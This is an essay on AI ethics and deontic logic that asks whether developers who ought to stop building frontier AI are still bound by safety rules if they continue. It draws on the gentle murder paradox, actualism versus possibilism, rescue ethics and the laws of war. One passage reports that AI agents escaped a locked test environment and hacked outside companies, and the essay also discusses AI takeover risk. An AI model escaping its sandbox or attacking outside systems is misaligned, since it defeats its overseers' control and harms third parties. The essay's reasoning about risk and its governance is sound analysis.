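# Rules of Conduct for AI Developers Who Proceed with Unjustified High-Risk Development

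## The question and the developers it concerns

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The leaders of several of these companies have said publicly that such systems could cause human extinction, yet they continue to build them. In October 2026 Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock-market flotation, in which it told prospective investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Risk factors took up 93 of the document's 335 pages, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company went public on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion, the largest flotation on record (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*,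 2026).

The permission question is whether a company in this position may do the work at all. A separate question is how it should do the work, including which tests it should run before it trains a larger model, how well it should guard the model against theft, and what it should tell the public. A rule that answers this second question is a conduct norm. It applies to whoever does the work, permitted or not, just as a speed limit applies to both a car's owner and a car thief.

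The hard case for conduct norms is the unjustified developer, one that proceeds although it ought not to. The existence of such developers is assumed in order to pose the problem, and the companies dispute that the description fits them. Under this assumption, the developer has a duty to stop, which continues for as long as it keeps working. Separation is the view that conduct norms can be stated, and can bind developers, whether or not they are permitted to proceed.

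Much of the dispute about permission concerns which risk to measure. Absolute risk is the total chance that a developer's systems (or, where stated, the whole industry's) cause a catastrophe. Marginal risk is the risk one developer adds to what others would impose anyway. Suppose five companies are about to build equally dangerous systems. Each one's absolute risk may be large, but if one withdrew, the total might fall only a little because four would remain, though calculating the reduction properly is a problem in itself. A developer can therefore admit that its absolute risk is grave and still claim that its marginal risk is small, or even that its presence makes the world safer.

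### How grave the developers think the risk is

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10%. *The State of AI* quotes him as adding that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human.

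Six weeks earlier, both men had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026 from employees of frontier companies. The commentator Zvi reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The signatories write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating past anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that every company and every country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing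 automated AI development.

The letter drew 1,134 signatures on its first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Zvi quotes a tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which the signatories make up about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

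The letter is good evidence that many senior people inside these companies take the danger seriously, but not that they think their own work is unjustified. The signatories ask for the ability to brake but, as The Decoder points out, don't call for a stop or a pause. The wording also allowed people with very different views to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race" and must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive. A colleague who goes by viemccoy also signed, but wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping". Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence with current methods, thought the text played down the danger. He described the experts as split between those who see a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation and those who see a chance of 90% or more, and said that a bridge would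 be closed at once if engineers disagreed about it in this way.

None of these figures is a measurement. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Soares's colleague Aaron Scher cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave "something like" a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the fear of an unstoppable takeover is overblown and worries more about a few firms controlling what people read and see. The developers' own estimates are still especially relevant to whether they may proceed, because a company that puts the risk at one in ten and goes ahead has to justify taking a risk of that size, whatever the true figure.

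### The case that proceeding is unjustified

The case rests on three features of the risk: the people who bear it did not agree to it, nobody could undo the harm, and most of the gains go to those who choose to take it.

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work), argues that a person may stake his own life on a bet that could make him rich, but may not stake his neighbour's without consent, even if the neighbour would also profit. The essay gives the example of a surgeon who drugs a short-sighted stranger in an alley and corrects his eyesight without asking. Even if the operation succeeds, the surgeon has harmed the stranger by taking away his power to choose. The Future of Life Institute's open letter on superintelligence, signed by more than 50,000 people and reproduced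 in a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, also makes consent a condition. It calls for a prohibition that should last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".

A commenter on the essay objected that the same argument would have condemned industrialisation, which also transformed people's lives without their consent. The objection is strong against an argument based on consent alone, and the essayist concedes that the world cannot hold a referendum on every invention. It is weaker when the harm is extinction. After a factory's pollution causes damage, society can regulate the factory and survivors can claim compensation, but extinction would leave nobody to do either.

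Irreversibility also matters because gambles repeat. *On extinction risk over time and AI* compares accepting extinction risks to playing Russian roulette for prize money. However large the prize, a player who keeps accepting "one more" round eventually dies. If a civilisation takes ten independent 10% risks, its chance of surviving them all is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The essay allows two exceptions: AI might lower the total risk of extinction by reducing other dangers, or the alternative might be a fate worse than extinction. One reply questions the comparison on the grounds that a developer that succeeds reaches a state of lasting safety in which nobody has to play again. The decision would then depend on what would happen if the developer held back.

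Shareholders and staff receive a large part of the gains early and in money, while a catastrophe would harm everyone. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) shows how this can lead ordinary people to take such risks. For example, the head of a project might think there is a 1% chance that the next model will end humanity. She might care a great deal about humanity, but less than ten times as much as about her career. If calling off the project would badly damage that career, she goes ahead. If she also believes that a competitor would deploy the same thing next month, she sees even less harm in going ahead.

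### The developers' case

Developers first point to the benefits. Anthropic's founders told investors that they started the company in large part "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", and the company expects leaps in curing disease and in productivity, according to Mint. If these hopes are sound, delay also harms people, including patients who die before a cure arrives.

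The argument from rivals is the more important one. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, an essay by a critic, sets it out fairly: a company may think it better to build AGI first than to leave the lead to a less careful firm, or to China. According to Semafor's summary of his January 2026 essay, Amodei argues that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. This argument about rivals is a claim about marginal risk, so it can be true even where the absolute risk is terrible. Whether it is true depends on facts that are hard to establish: whether the rival would carry on if the careful firm stopped, whether the careful firm is in fact more careful, and whether its presence makes the others develop faster. Each competitor can also offer the same excuse, and they will all race if they all act on it.

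Finally, developers say they need frontier systems to study how to make such systems safe. Some hope that stronger models will work out how to build safer successors, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, voiced in a September 2026 post, as Fortune (2026) reported. In the same post, he called a race towards self-improving AI risky and favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules. The research argument depends on the argument from rivals more than it first appears to. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* observes that developers need large models now to align larger ones later only if something makes the larger ones likely to arrive soon. If no one were about to build those larger models, the research would no longer be urgent.

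That essay asks companies to say publicly which circumstances justify their work and which observable changes would lead them to stop. A later reviewer of the essay wrote that none of the labs had done so. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic answers its critics by claiming some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and pointing to its responsible scaling policy, a published safety framework on when to slow down or add protections.

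### A dispute about the ethics of delay

Some utilitarians dispute the basic argument for delaying AI development. The usual version, popular among people who give great weight to the far future, is that extinction would destroy nearly all the value the future could hold, whereas delay only postpones it, so even a slight cut in the risk of extinction is worth a long wait. Slower development would bring such a cut by giving researchers more time. The critics accept this reasoning for an asteroid, which would leave no civilisation behind, but reply that an AI takeover would leave the AIs, which might build a civilisation of their own. Counting that outcome as an almost total loss requires a further premise, for example that the AIs' lives would have little moral worth, or that the human species matters for its own sake. A utilitarian who counts welfare wherever it occurs cannot simply assume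 either. For people alive today, who may die waiting for better medicine, faster development could also be worth a small risk of extinction.

Opponents answer that the critics also rely on a bold premise, because nobody has shown that a civilisation of AIs would be worth as much as ours. The utilitarian critique also largely does not answer the objection from consent, because killing eight billion people who never agreed to the gamble would wrong them, no matter who came after them. But it casts doubt on the claim that a delay of almost any length is worth almost any sacrifice.

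### Why the question of conduct remains

If the critics are right, developers ought to stop this work, but they have not. TVW reports that the US government has opted for a voluntary partnership in which intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release, and that President Trump has signed orders to limit state regulation. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies themselves to work together on pacing, in an open letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The sponsors had not ordered a halt, so they were asking for better conduct. Plaintiffs have sued to make companies stop. OpenAI paused some training after the July break-out, but by November both OpenAI and Anthropic were offering new frontier models, which Zvi lists in *AI #195*.

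While the work continues, the people at risk have a stake in how it is done. A shipowner ought to keep an unseaworthy vessel in port, but if he sends it out anyway, the passengers have every reason to want lifeboats on board. A harm-minimising constraint is a conduct norm meant to reduce the harm or risk of an activity that continues. Such constraints also have a practical attraction, because people who disagree about whether the activity is permissible might still agree on them. The licensing objection is the claim that rules for a wrongful activity legitimise it, prolong it or cause more of it, as lifeboats might if they led more passengers to buy tickets.

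### Whom the rules address

An unjustified developer may know that it is in the wrong. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who comes close to accusing Anthropic of this when he says that its leaders warn in public of extinction and boast to investors of self-improving AI as a "competitive advantage". The contrast is awkward for the company, but it does not prove bad faith, because someone who sincerely believed that the safest firm must lead would say both things. Further argument about permission achieves little with a firm that does know it is in the wrong, because it has already heard the argument and gone ahead. Such a firm will follow a conduct norm only because of sanctions, self-interest, or whatever scruples it has left.

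A developer may instead believe, wrongly, that it is justified. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic suggests in its prospectus that it is the company best placed to deal with the risks of AI. If the critics are right, Anthropic is probably a developer of this kind. Such a firm will ignore any rule that begins "if your work is unjustified", because it will assume that the rule is meant for somebody else. The rule therefore has to apply to a specific activity, such as training models above a certain capability, whether or not the work is justified. It also needs checks from outside the company, since a firm that was too optimistic about whether it should proceed may also be too optimistic about its safeguards.

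A developer may also be unable to tell whether its work is justified. The answer may depend on what rivals would do, or on whether alignment is solvable in the time available, and the developer may have no good way to find out. Norms that make sense whether or not the work is justified suit such a developer well, and it has a particular reason to write down in advance what evidence would make it stop. Outsiders will often struggle to say which of these descriptions fits a given company, and one company can employ people who fit each of them. Gao and viemccoy, who had the same employer, signed the same letter, but Gao signed to slow a race that he calls deadly, while viemccoy promised to fight any permanent pause.

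## How a duty can bind someone who is already doing wrong

The rule "If you continue, take safeguards" applies to a developer that is, by assumption, already breaking its duty to stop. Such rules are common in ordinary life. Someone who has hurt a friend ought to apologise, and a borrower who keeps library books too long ought to pay the fine (both examples are from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*). Logicians call a duty that applies only if someone breaks another duty a contrary-to-duty obligation, and they have had great trouble fitting such duties into deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission. This matters for AI developers because one natural way of writing the rule down turns it into a duty to continue.

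### The gentle murder paradox

In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester considered two rules: nobody may commit murder, and anyone who does commit murder ought to do it gently. Both seem right, and they seem to fit together, yet Forrester derived a contradiction from them. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, sets out the derivation in full, and it works the same way for a developer. Let C stand for "the developer continues" and S for "the developer continues with safeguards". O(p) means "it ought to be that p", ¬ means "not", and → means "if ... then". The derivation needs three principles:

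- Detachment: if O(p → q), and p is true, then O(q).
- Closure: if p entails q, and O(p), then O(q).
- Consistency: O(p) and O(¬p) are never both true.

It then runs as follows.

1. O(¬C). The developer ought not to continue. This is the duty to stop.
2. O(C → S). It ought to be that, if the developer continues, it continues with safeguards. This is the conduct norm.
3. C → O(S). If the developer continues, it ought to continue with safeguards (from 2, by detachment).
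4. C. The developer does continue.
5. O(S). So it ought to continue with safeguards (from 3 and 4).
6. S entails C. Continuing with safeguards is a way of continuing.
7. O(C). So it ought to continue (from 5 and 6, by closure).
8. Lines 1 and 7 contradict each other, by consistency.

Line 7 is worse than an ordinary contradiction because it turns a rule meant to limit the damage into a duty to do the damaging thing. If the derivation were sound, nobody could consistently accept both the duty to stop and the conduct norm, and the licensing objection would be true as a matter of logic.

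Detachment is an obvious step to question. *Reply to “Forrester's Paradox”* (1986) lists it as an addition to standard deontic logic, the simplest and best-known system. In that system, O(p) means that p holds in every ideal world, where a possible world is a complete way that things might go. The developer has stopped in every ideal world, so no ideal world contains a developer that continues without safeguards, and O(C → S) is vacuously true. What the real developer does has no effect on the ideal worlds, so O(S) does not follow from O(C → S) and C.

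Dropping detachment avoids the contradiction but leaves the rule without content. If the developer has stopped in every ideal world, then "if it continues, it continues *without* safeguards" is also true in every ideal world, simply because it never continues there. Both the careful rule and the reckless one therefore hold in standard deontic logic. The alternative is to start from line 3 and treat "if it continues, it ought to take safeguards" as the rule itself. This gives the rule content, but the contradiction returns even without detachment.

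### Repairs that block the inference

Forrester himself was suspicious of closure, and there are independent reasons to doubt it. For example, if you ought to mail a letter, closure implies that you ought to mail it or burn it. But Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, think that some version of closure must be kept, because a person who must not kill has to be able to infer that he must not kill by strangling. Likewise, a developer that must not train a certain kind of model has to be able to infer that it must not train one in a rented data centre.

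Giving up consistency is even less attractive. The developer would then have both a duty to continue and a duty not to, although the original rules created no such conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that in the usual family of deontic logics, a single conflict of this kind makes everything both obligatory and forbidden.

Sinnott-Armstrong (1985), in *A Solution to Forrester's Paradox of Gentle Murder*, defends a reply about scope, meaning how much of the sentence the word "ought" governs. Applied to the developer, the reply is that line 5 should read "there is a training run under way, and it ought to be a safe one". Here "ought" covers the run's safety but not its existence, so it doesn't follow that the run ought to take place. Philosophers had already used this reply on the older Good Samaritan puzzle, in which the Samaritan ought to help a robbery victim although there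 ought to have been no robbery. Forrester thought the adverb "gently" blocked the reply in his case. The robbery and the help are two events, whereas a murder and its gentleness are not. Some safeguards, such as guarding a finished model against theft, are like the Samaritan's help. Others, such as training in small steps, are like gentleness because they exist only as ways of training. For these, the scope reply must treat the manner of an act as something that can be obligatory on its own, which is defensible but needs an argument.

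Joaquin offers a different diagnosis. Following the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, he holds that when we talk about what agents ought to do, the things that are obligatory are imperatives, such as "Amanda, clean your room". He thinks it makes no sense to call a *fact* obligatory. On this view, we can't infer one imperative from another just because one description of an act entails another. So "take safeguards as you continue" can be binding while "continue" is not.

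One of Joaquin's own examples raises a problem for this reply. He accepts that "go and clean your room" entails "go to your room". "Continue, and take safeguards" looks like the same sort of double command, so it would entail "continue". To avoid this, the reply must treat the developer's continuing as the circumstance in which the command applies, and the safeguards as the only thing commanded. That is close to Castañeda's full theory, but it is also close to the scope reply. Another problem is that some conditional duties concern states of affairs, not acts. Prakken and Sergot give the example of a regulation that a holiday cottage must have no fence, but that if there is one, it must be white.

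The problem can also arise without any entailment between the two duties. The Internet Encyclopedia's main case concerns a promise, but it can be adapted to AI development. Suppose a developer ought to stop training a dangerous model but does not. If it stops, it ought not to announce that it is training one, because the announcement would be false. If it does not stop, it ought to make the announcement. Standard deontic logic then yields both a duty not to make the announcement, because the developer has stopped in the ideal worlds, and a duty to make it, because the developer has not in fact stopped. The scope reply does not apply here, since making an announcement doesn't entail doing what it describes. Castañeda's theory avoids the conflict but produces what logicians call the pragmatic oddity, a duty both to stop and to announce that one has not stopped.

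### Ranking the ways of doing wrong

Prakken and Sergot trace these failures to standard deontic logic sorting worlds only into ideal and non-ideal. "If you kill, kill gently" is a comparison among non-ideal worlds, so to express it we need to rank worlds from better to worse. Bengt Hansson (1969) and David Lewis (1974) built logics that do this. Their logics use dyadic obligations, which have two places. O(A | B), read "given B, it ought to be that A", is true when A holds in all the best worlds in which B holds. A plain duty is the special case in which nothing is given, so the comparison covers every world open to the agent.

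Suppose the critics are right that a developer's best option is to stop, the second best is to continue with safeguards, and the worst is to continue without them.

| What is given | Options compared | Best of these | What ought to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stop; continue with safeguards; continue without | Stop | The developer stops |
| The developer continues | Continue with safeguards; continue without | Continue with safeguards | The developer takes safeguards |

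If the developer continues, it has a duty to take safeguards, because it takes them in the best of the worlds where it continues. This doesn't make continuing permissible. In this logic, something is permitted if it happens in at least one of the best worlds, and the best world here is the one where the developer stops. The fact that it is actually continuing doesn't change the ranking. Stopping breaks no duties, continuing with safeguards breaks the duty to stop, and continuing without them breaks both that duty and the duty to take safeguards. The duty to take safeguards can therefore bind a developer that is already doing wrong, because it forbids a second wrong that the developer could still commit.

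The contradiction disappears because O(S | C) and C together don't yield O(S). A duty that holds given C doesn't become unconditional when C is true. The logic does contain the formula O(C | C), or "given that the developer continues, it ought to continue." Critics have often called this a basic flaw in such systems. Prakken and Sergot reply that the formula means only that the best of the worlds where the developer continues are worlds where it continues. Nobody could violate such a duty, so it doesn't guide the developer's choices, let alone permit it to continue.

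The conditional duty does become detached, and so a plain duty, if the context is beyond anyone's power to change. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download cannot take them back. It broke its duty to keep them private and can no longer have that duty, but it now has a plain duty to do whatever reduces the damage. Prakken and Sergot insist that an agent's resolve, however firm, does not remove the original duty, so a developer that is merely determined to go on training still has it.

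Some rival systems handle this less well. José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguish ideal obligations from actual ones, and in their system the actual ones depend on what is fixed *given what the agent has decided*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this lets an agent escape an obligation too easily, just by intending not to fulfil it. On such a theory, if a company's board voted to continue, its duty to stop would become only an ideal obligation and would no longer bind what the company does next.

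A breach also differs from an exception. Prakken and Sergot add a rule to the cottage example that a cottage by the sea may have a fence. The owner of a seaside cottage with a fence has broken no rule. The owner of an inland cottage with a white fence has obeyed the rule on colour, but he has still broken the rule against fences and must pay any fine for it. A developer that continues with good safeguards is like the inland owner. Theories that treat the conditional duty as overriding the original one miss this difference, because they imply that the careful developer is no longer breaking the duty to stop.

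The ranking also makes the separation precise. Whether a developer that continues ought to take safeguards depends only on how continuing with them compares with continuing without them, while whether it may continue depends on where stopping ranks. Critics put stopping first. A developer that thinks its presence makes the world safer puts continuing with safeguards first, stopping second and continuing without safeguards last. On that ranking it ought to continue with safeguards, but if it is not going to take them, it ought to stop. An enthusiast might put stopping last. All three accept that a developer that continues ought to take safeguards, but they disagree about whether it may continue. The laws of war make a similar separation, since their rules for soldiers apply whichever side is in the right.

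The agreement has a limit because each world in the ranking is a whole course of events. If safeguards led the work to last longer or grow larger, a world with safeguards could be worse than one without them. The licensing objection is that this does happen, and it cannot be refuted by the logic alone.

### What the ranking leaves out

Prakken and Sergot defend this account as a starting point but argue that it misses something basic. Suppose the cottage rules say that there must be no dog and no sign, but that if there is a dog, there must be a warning sign. On a natural reading these rules clash, because someone with a dog must both put up a sign and not put one up. In the Hansson–Lewis systems they don't clash. The best worlds have no dog and no sign, the best of the worlds with a dog have a sign, and the logic doesn't connect the two. Prakken and Sergot call cases with this structure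 "the considerate assassin", after an example in which a man must not kill and must not offer anyone a cigarette, but if he kills someone, must offer his victim a cigarette first.

The general complaint is that the bare logic doesn't guarantee that a rule for wrongdoers will respect the other rules in force. A developer that breaks its duty to stop is still forbidden to deceive the public or steal data. But the logic permits any ranking of worlds, including one where the developer deceives the public in the best of the worlds in which it continues. The same gap appears over time. If I break a promise to attend my neighbour's birthday party, I must still pay my taxes, yet nothing in the standard temporal systems carries the tax duty over from the situation where I kept the promise to the one where I broke it.

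The two authors try to close the gap by ranking worlds according to the duties each one violates, giving priority to duties from more ideal contexts. The attempt only partly succeeds. They prove that, in a Hansson–Lewis system, any simple principle that passes duties down from ideal contexts to less ideal ones implies that no duties are logically independent.

They also find that consistency depends on which duties the rule-giver has stated. "No dogs, but if there is a dog, it must be a poodle" is consistent. If the rule-giver adds "no poodles", the set becomes inconsistent on their reading, although a ban on poodles already follows from the ban on dogs. They conclude that the logic must treat explicitly stated duties separately from those that merely follow, but they leave most of the details unfinished. It is therefore safer for anyone drafting rules for developers to list the duties that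 should still apply after a breach, such as honesty towards regulators, than to rely on readers to infer them.

### A developer can stop at any moment

The gentle murderer chooses once, but a developer's project goes on for months or years, and the company could end it in any week. Whether the project will continue is therefore never settled in advance, in the way that the publication of a model's weights is settled once it has happened. But the company has to make decisions today whose value depends on what it will choose later, so it needs to know whether it may treat its own future choices as given.

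Philosophers call this question the dispute between actualism and possibilism. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, trace it to an argument in deontic logic about whether utilitarianism is coherent. The standard case is Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described in 1986. An editor invites the professor, who is the best person for the job, to review a book. The best thing he can do is accept and write the review. If he accepts, however, he will never get around to writing it, which is the worst result. If he declines, somebody less qualified will write an adequate review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a similar case, in which a guest could behave well at an ex-partner's wedding but would in fact get drunk and ruin it.

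Actualists think the professor ought to decline, because declining would actually turn out better than accepting. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because the best he can do is accept and write, and his laziness is no excuse for refusing. *Probabilism* frames the dispute as whether facts about what you would freely do in the future affect what you ought to do now.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to start a training run, and plans to halt if tests show warning signs. Starting and halting in time would be worth 2, since the company would learn something about safety. Starting and failing to halt would be worth –10, and not starting would be worth 0. Suppose also that commercial pressure would in fact keep the company going. A possibilist must say that the company ought to start the run, because starting and halting is the best course it can take. An actualist will say that it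 ought not to start. Because the company would not halt, following the possibilist's advice would lead to the worst outcome, even though possibilism sounds like the stricter doctrine. Whether the company would actually halt is also a question for any safety framework that relies on a promise to halt later.

The case is different when the developer is deciding whether to buy security equipment for a model that it will build next year but shouldn't. For a possibilist, the developer's best course is not to build the model, so it wouldn't need the equipment. She can say only that the developer ought to buy the equipment *if* it is going to build the model, which is a conditional duty of the kind that the ranking of worlds supports. An actualist can say that the developer has an unconditional duty to buy it, because buying would lead to a better result than not buying. The actualist need not approve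 of the model, because the developer will still have the option of not building when the time comes, and ought to take it if the result would be better. Actualists hold fixed what would follow each present option, but not which of those options the agent will take.

The weakness of actualism is that it lets agents with bad dispositions avoid incurring obligations, an objection Timmerman and Cohen raise. If a company that shut down today would secretly restart next month with worse security, an actualist has to say that it ought not to shut down today, so its own untrustworthiness releases it from a duty that an honest company would have.

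A developer's appeal to its rivals doesn't have this defect. What a rival will do is outside the developer's control, so actualists and possibilists can both take it as given. "If we stopped, they would carry on" is therefore a legitimate kind of reason, if it is true. A possibilist will give no weight to "If we stopped, we would only start again", because that is a claim about the speaker's own choices. The same distinction applies between a company and its staff. An engineer who cannot halt the project may treat her employer's decision to go on as a fact about other people. On either view, she could have a plain duty to work on the project's safeguards if she stays, though she would also have to ask whether she ought to leave.

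Several philosophers have looked for a position between these two. Securitists count a later action as an option only if the agent can ensure it by what it decides now. On this view, the developer's plan to halt does not count if it rests on a promise alone, but it would count if the company gave an outside body the power to switch off the run. *Probabilism* offers a solution for agents whose future is open, so that there may be no fact yet about what they would do. It is natural in that case to weigh the possible choices by their probabilities. With the values above, starting the run is better than not starting only if the company's chance of halting in time is above 83%. This seems the most useful approach for a real company, which can rarely be certain of its own resolve and has some reason to overestimate it.

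### Half-measures and the all-or-nothing problem

Someone who thinks developers ought to stop may be uneasy about recommending safeguards to them, because continuing with safeguards is still wrong. Joe Horton raised a similar difficulty in 2017 with a rescue case, which Pummer (2019) retells in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. Two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save both by making the same sacrifice. It seems permissible to do nothing, because losing your arms is a great deal to ask, but wrong to save only one, because you could save both without sacrificing more. Horton adds the seemingly obvious principle that if one option is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to take the permissible one rather than the wrong one. It follows that you ought to save neither child rather than save one, which is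 very hard to believe.

Horton answers that if you are willing to give up your arms to save one child, you can no longer cite the sacrifice as a reason for not saving both. So you ought to save both, and if you are not going to, you ought to save one. Pummer objects that this asks more of a generous person than of a selfish one. If two people each kept their arms and let both children die, only the one who had been willing to help would have done wrong. Applied to companies, Horton's view would also let a firm reduce its obligations by being unwilling to spend anything on safety.

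Pummer instead rejects the obvious-sounding principle, based on a second case. You can press one button to save a hundred children, or another to save the same hundred and also save a separate child from losing a foot. Either button drops you into a pit of red-hot coals, and you are permitted to press neither. Pressing the first button is wrong because it needlessly lets a child lose a foot. But it would be absurd to say that if you are not going to save the foot, you ought to let a hundred children die. Pummer proposes that the lesser rescue is *conditionally* permissible, meaning that if you are not going to do the best thing, you may do the next best thing or nothing. He says explicitly that this does not make the lesser rescue permissible without that condition.

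*Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* offers an explanation of how a wrong act can be better than a permissible one. Whether an act is wrong depends on the reasons for it and on the agent's prerogatives, which can justify an option without counting in its favour. One option defeats another if the reasons for it outweigh the other's reasons and prerogatives combined. The essay gives illustrative weights for Horton's case.

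| | Do nothing | Save one | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prerogatives | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Saving both (10) defeats saving one (5), so saving one is wrong. Saving both doesn't defeat doing nothing (1 + 10 = 11), so doing nothing is permissible, even though there is far less reason to do nothing than to save one.

The unjustified developer has no comparable prerogative. In its case, stopping corresponds to saving both, careful work to saving one, and careless work to doing nothing. A prerogative of 10 for careless work would mean that profit or ambition entitles a company to endanger strangers to that degree. Without that prerogative, stopping defeats both of the other options, and careful work defeats careless work. The developer therefore has a conditional *duty* to take safeguards, whereas Pummer's rescuer has only a conditional permission. Pummer likewise holds that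 when a rescue requires no sacrifice, you ought to save both children, and if you do not, you ought to save one. So a developer can't say that if it isn't going to stop, it may as well do nothing about safety.

But "nothing" can also mean not building at all, and a half-measure may well be worse than that. The children are in danger whether or not the rescuer turns up, so even a partial rescue leaves them better off. A developer, however, may create the danger by entering the field. Suppose rivals alone impose a 10% risk of catastrophe. If a new company's arrival would raise the total to 11% with full safeguards and 12% with half of them, entering is worse than staying out in either case. If its arrival would lower the total to 8% with full safeguards and 9% with half, the company is a kind of rescuer. Entering with half the safeguards is then better than staying out, though it may still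 be wrong.

Developers who justify their work by pointing to rivals are in effect claiming to be rescuers. Even if they are right, that claim commits them to fairly strict duties. Gordon-Solmon (2020) holds that a rescuer who sacrifices her arms must save both victims rather than just one, because keeping her arms was the only protected interest she had at stake. Similarly, a company that has already accepted the expense and danger of working at the frontier can't cite them again as a reason to omit a safeguard that would add little to either.

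### Less wrong and permitted

In response to Horton's case, McMahan (2018) suggests in *Doing Good and Doing the Best* that saving only one child might be wrong and yet not impermissible, because it is better than another option that is permissible. Pummer finds it hard to see how an act could be both wrong and not impermissible, and he thinks conditional permission captures what is attractive in the idea. Even if McMahan is right about rescuers, his suggestion doesn't help an unjustified developer. Careful work is better than careless work, but that doesn't make it permissible, because careless work isn't permissible either.

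An act can be less wrong than another and still be very bad. Suppose that continuing without safeguards carries a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, and that a modest safeguard would cut this to 9.9%. The safeguard would save 8 million lives in expectation. A developer that left it out would commit a terrible further wrong, and the people at risk have every reason to demand it. But even with the safeguard, the expected death toll would be 792 million.

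Doing a wrong act more carefully does not make it permitted, because a permitted act breaks no duty and leaves nothing to sanction. A drunk driver who keeps to the speed limit does less wrong than one who speeds, and that may properly count in his favour at sentencing, but the police are still right to take his keys. Similarly, a developer's safeguards could earn it less blame or a smaller penalty than a careless competitor would deserve, but they could not show that it was entitled to proceed. For that, the developer would need to argue that continuing ranks at least as high as stopping, and perfect compliance with "if you continue, take safeguards" is no evidence that it does.

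## The laws of war as a model for separate rules

The law of war is the oldest working example of separate rules for whether to act and how to act. One body of rules, *jus ad bellum*, governs the decision to go to war. Under the United Nations Charter, a state may use force against another state only with the authority of the Security Council, or to defend itself or an ally against an armed attack. Another, *jus in bello*, governs the fighting. *Does war have rules?*, a guide for teams that build AI for the British military, lists the main rules for fighting: soldiers must never deliberately attack civilians, must treat prisoners humanely, must not use poison or chemical weapons, and must not launch attacks that do excessive harm compared with the military advantage they expect.

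The laws of war bind aggressors and defenders alike. An invading soldier who shoots a defending soldier in battle commits no crime under international law, although the leaders who ordered the invasion may well have committed one. A soldier on either side who shoots a prisoner commits a war crime. An unjustified developer is in much the same position as the invading army, which ought to withdraw but has rules to follow for as long as it stays.

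### How the rules came apart

The two bodies of rules began as one. Jeff McMahan writes in *Laws of War* that classical just war theorists judged soldiers by the same moral principles that apply outside war, and insisted on a just cause. *The Moral Equality of Combatants* traces the idea that soldiers on both sides have the same moral standing to the early fifteenth century, when it appeared as a challenge to the classical theory. As states grew more powerful, jurists cared less about which side was in the right. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, observed that peace treaties tended not to declare the defeated side the wrongdoer or charge it for the victor's costs. By the nineteenth century, the law allowed states to go to war whenever it suited their policy. In 1906 the scholar Amos Hershey wrote that international law simply took note of a war as a fact and prescribed rules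 for it.

After the world wars, states outlawed aggression but kept the rules on fighting. McMahan quotes Ingrid Detter, who surveyed the law of war in 2000 and admitted that such rules may seem unnecessary once nobody has a right to go to war. She answered that armed conflicts remain so numerous and intense that humanitarian rules are plainly needed. The period since the world wars is the better model for AI, because the rules on fighting now govern an activity that is usually illegal for at least one side.

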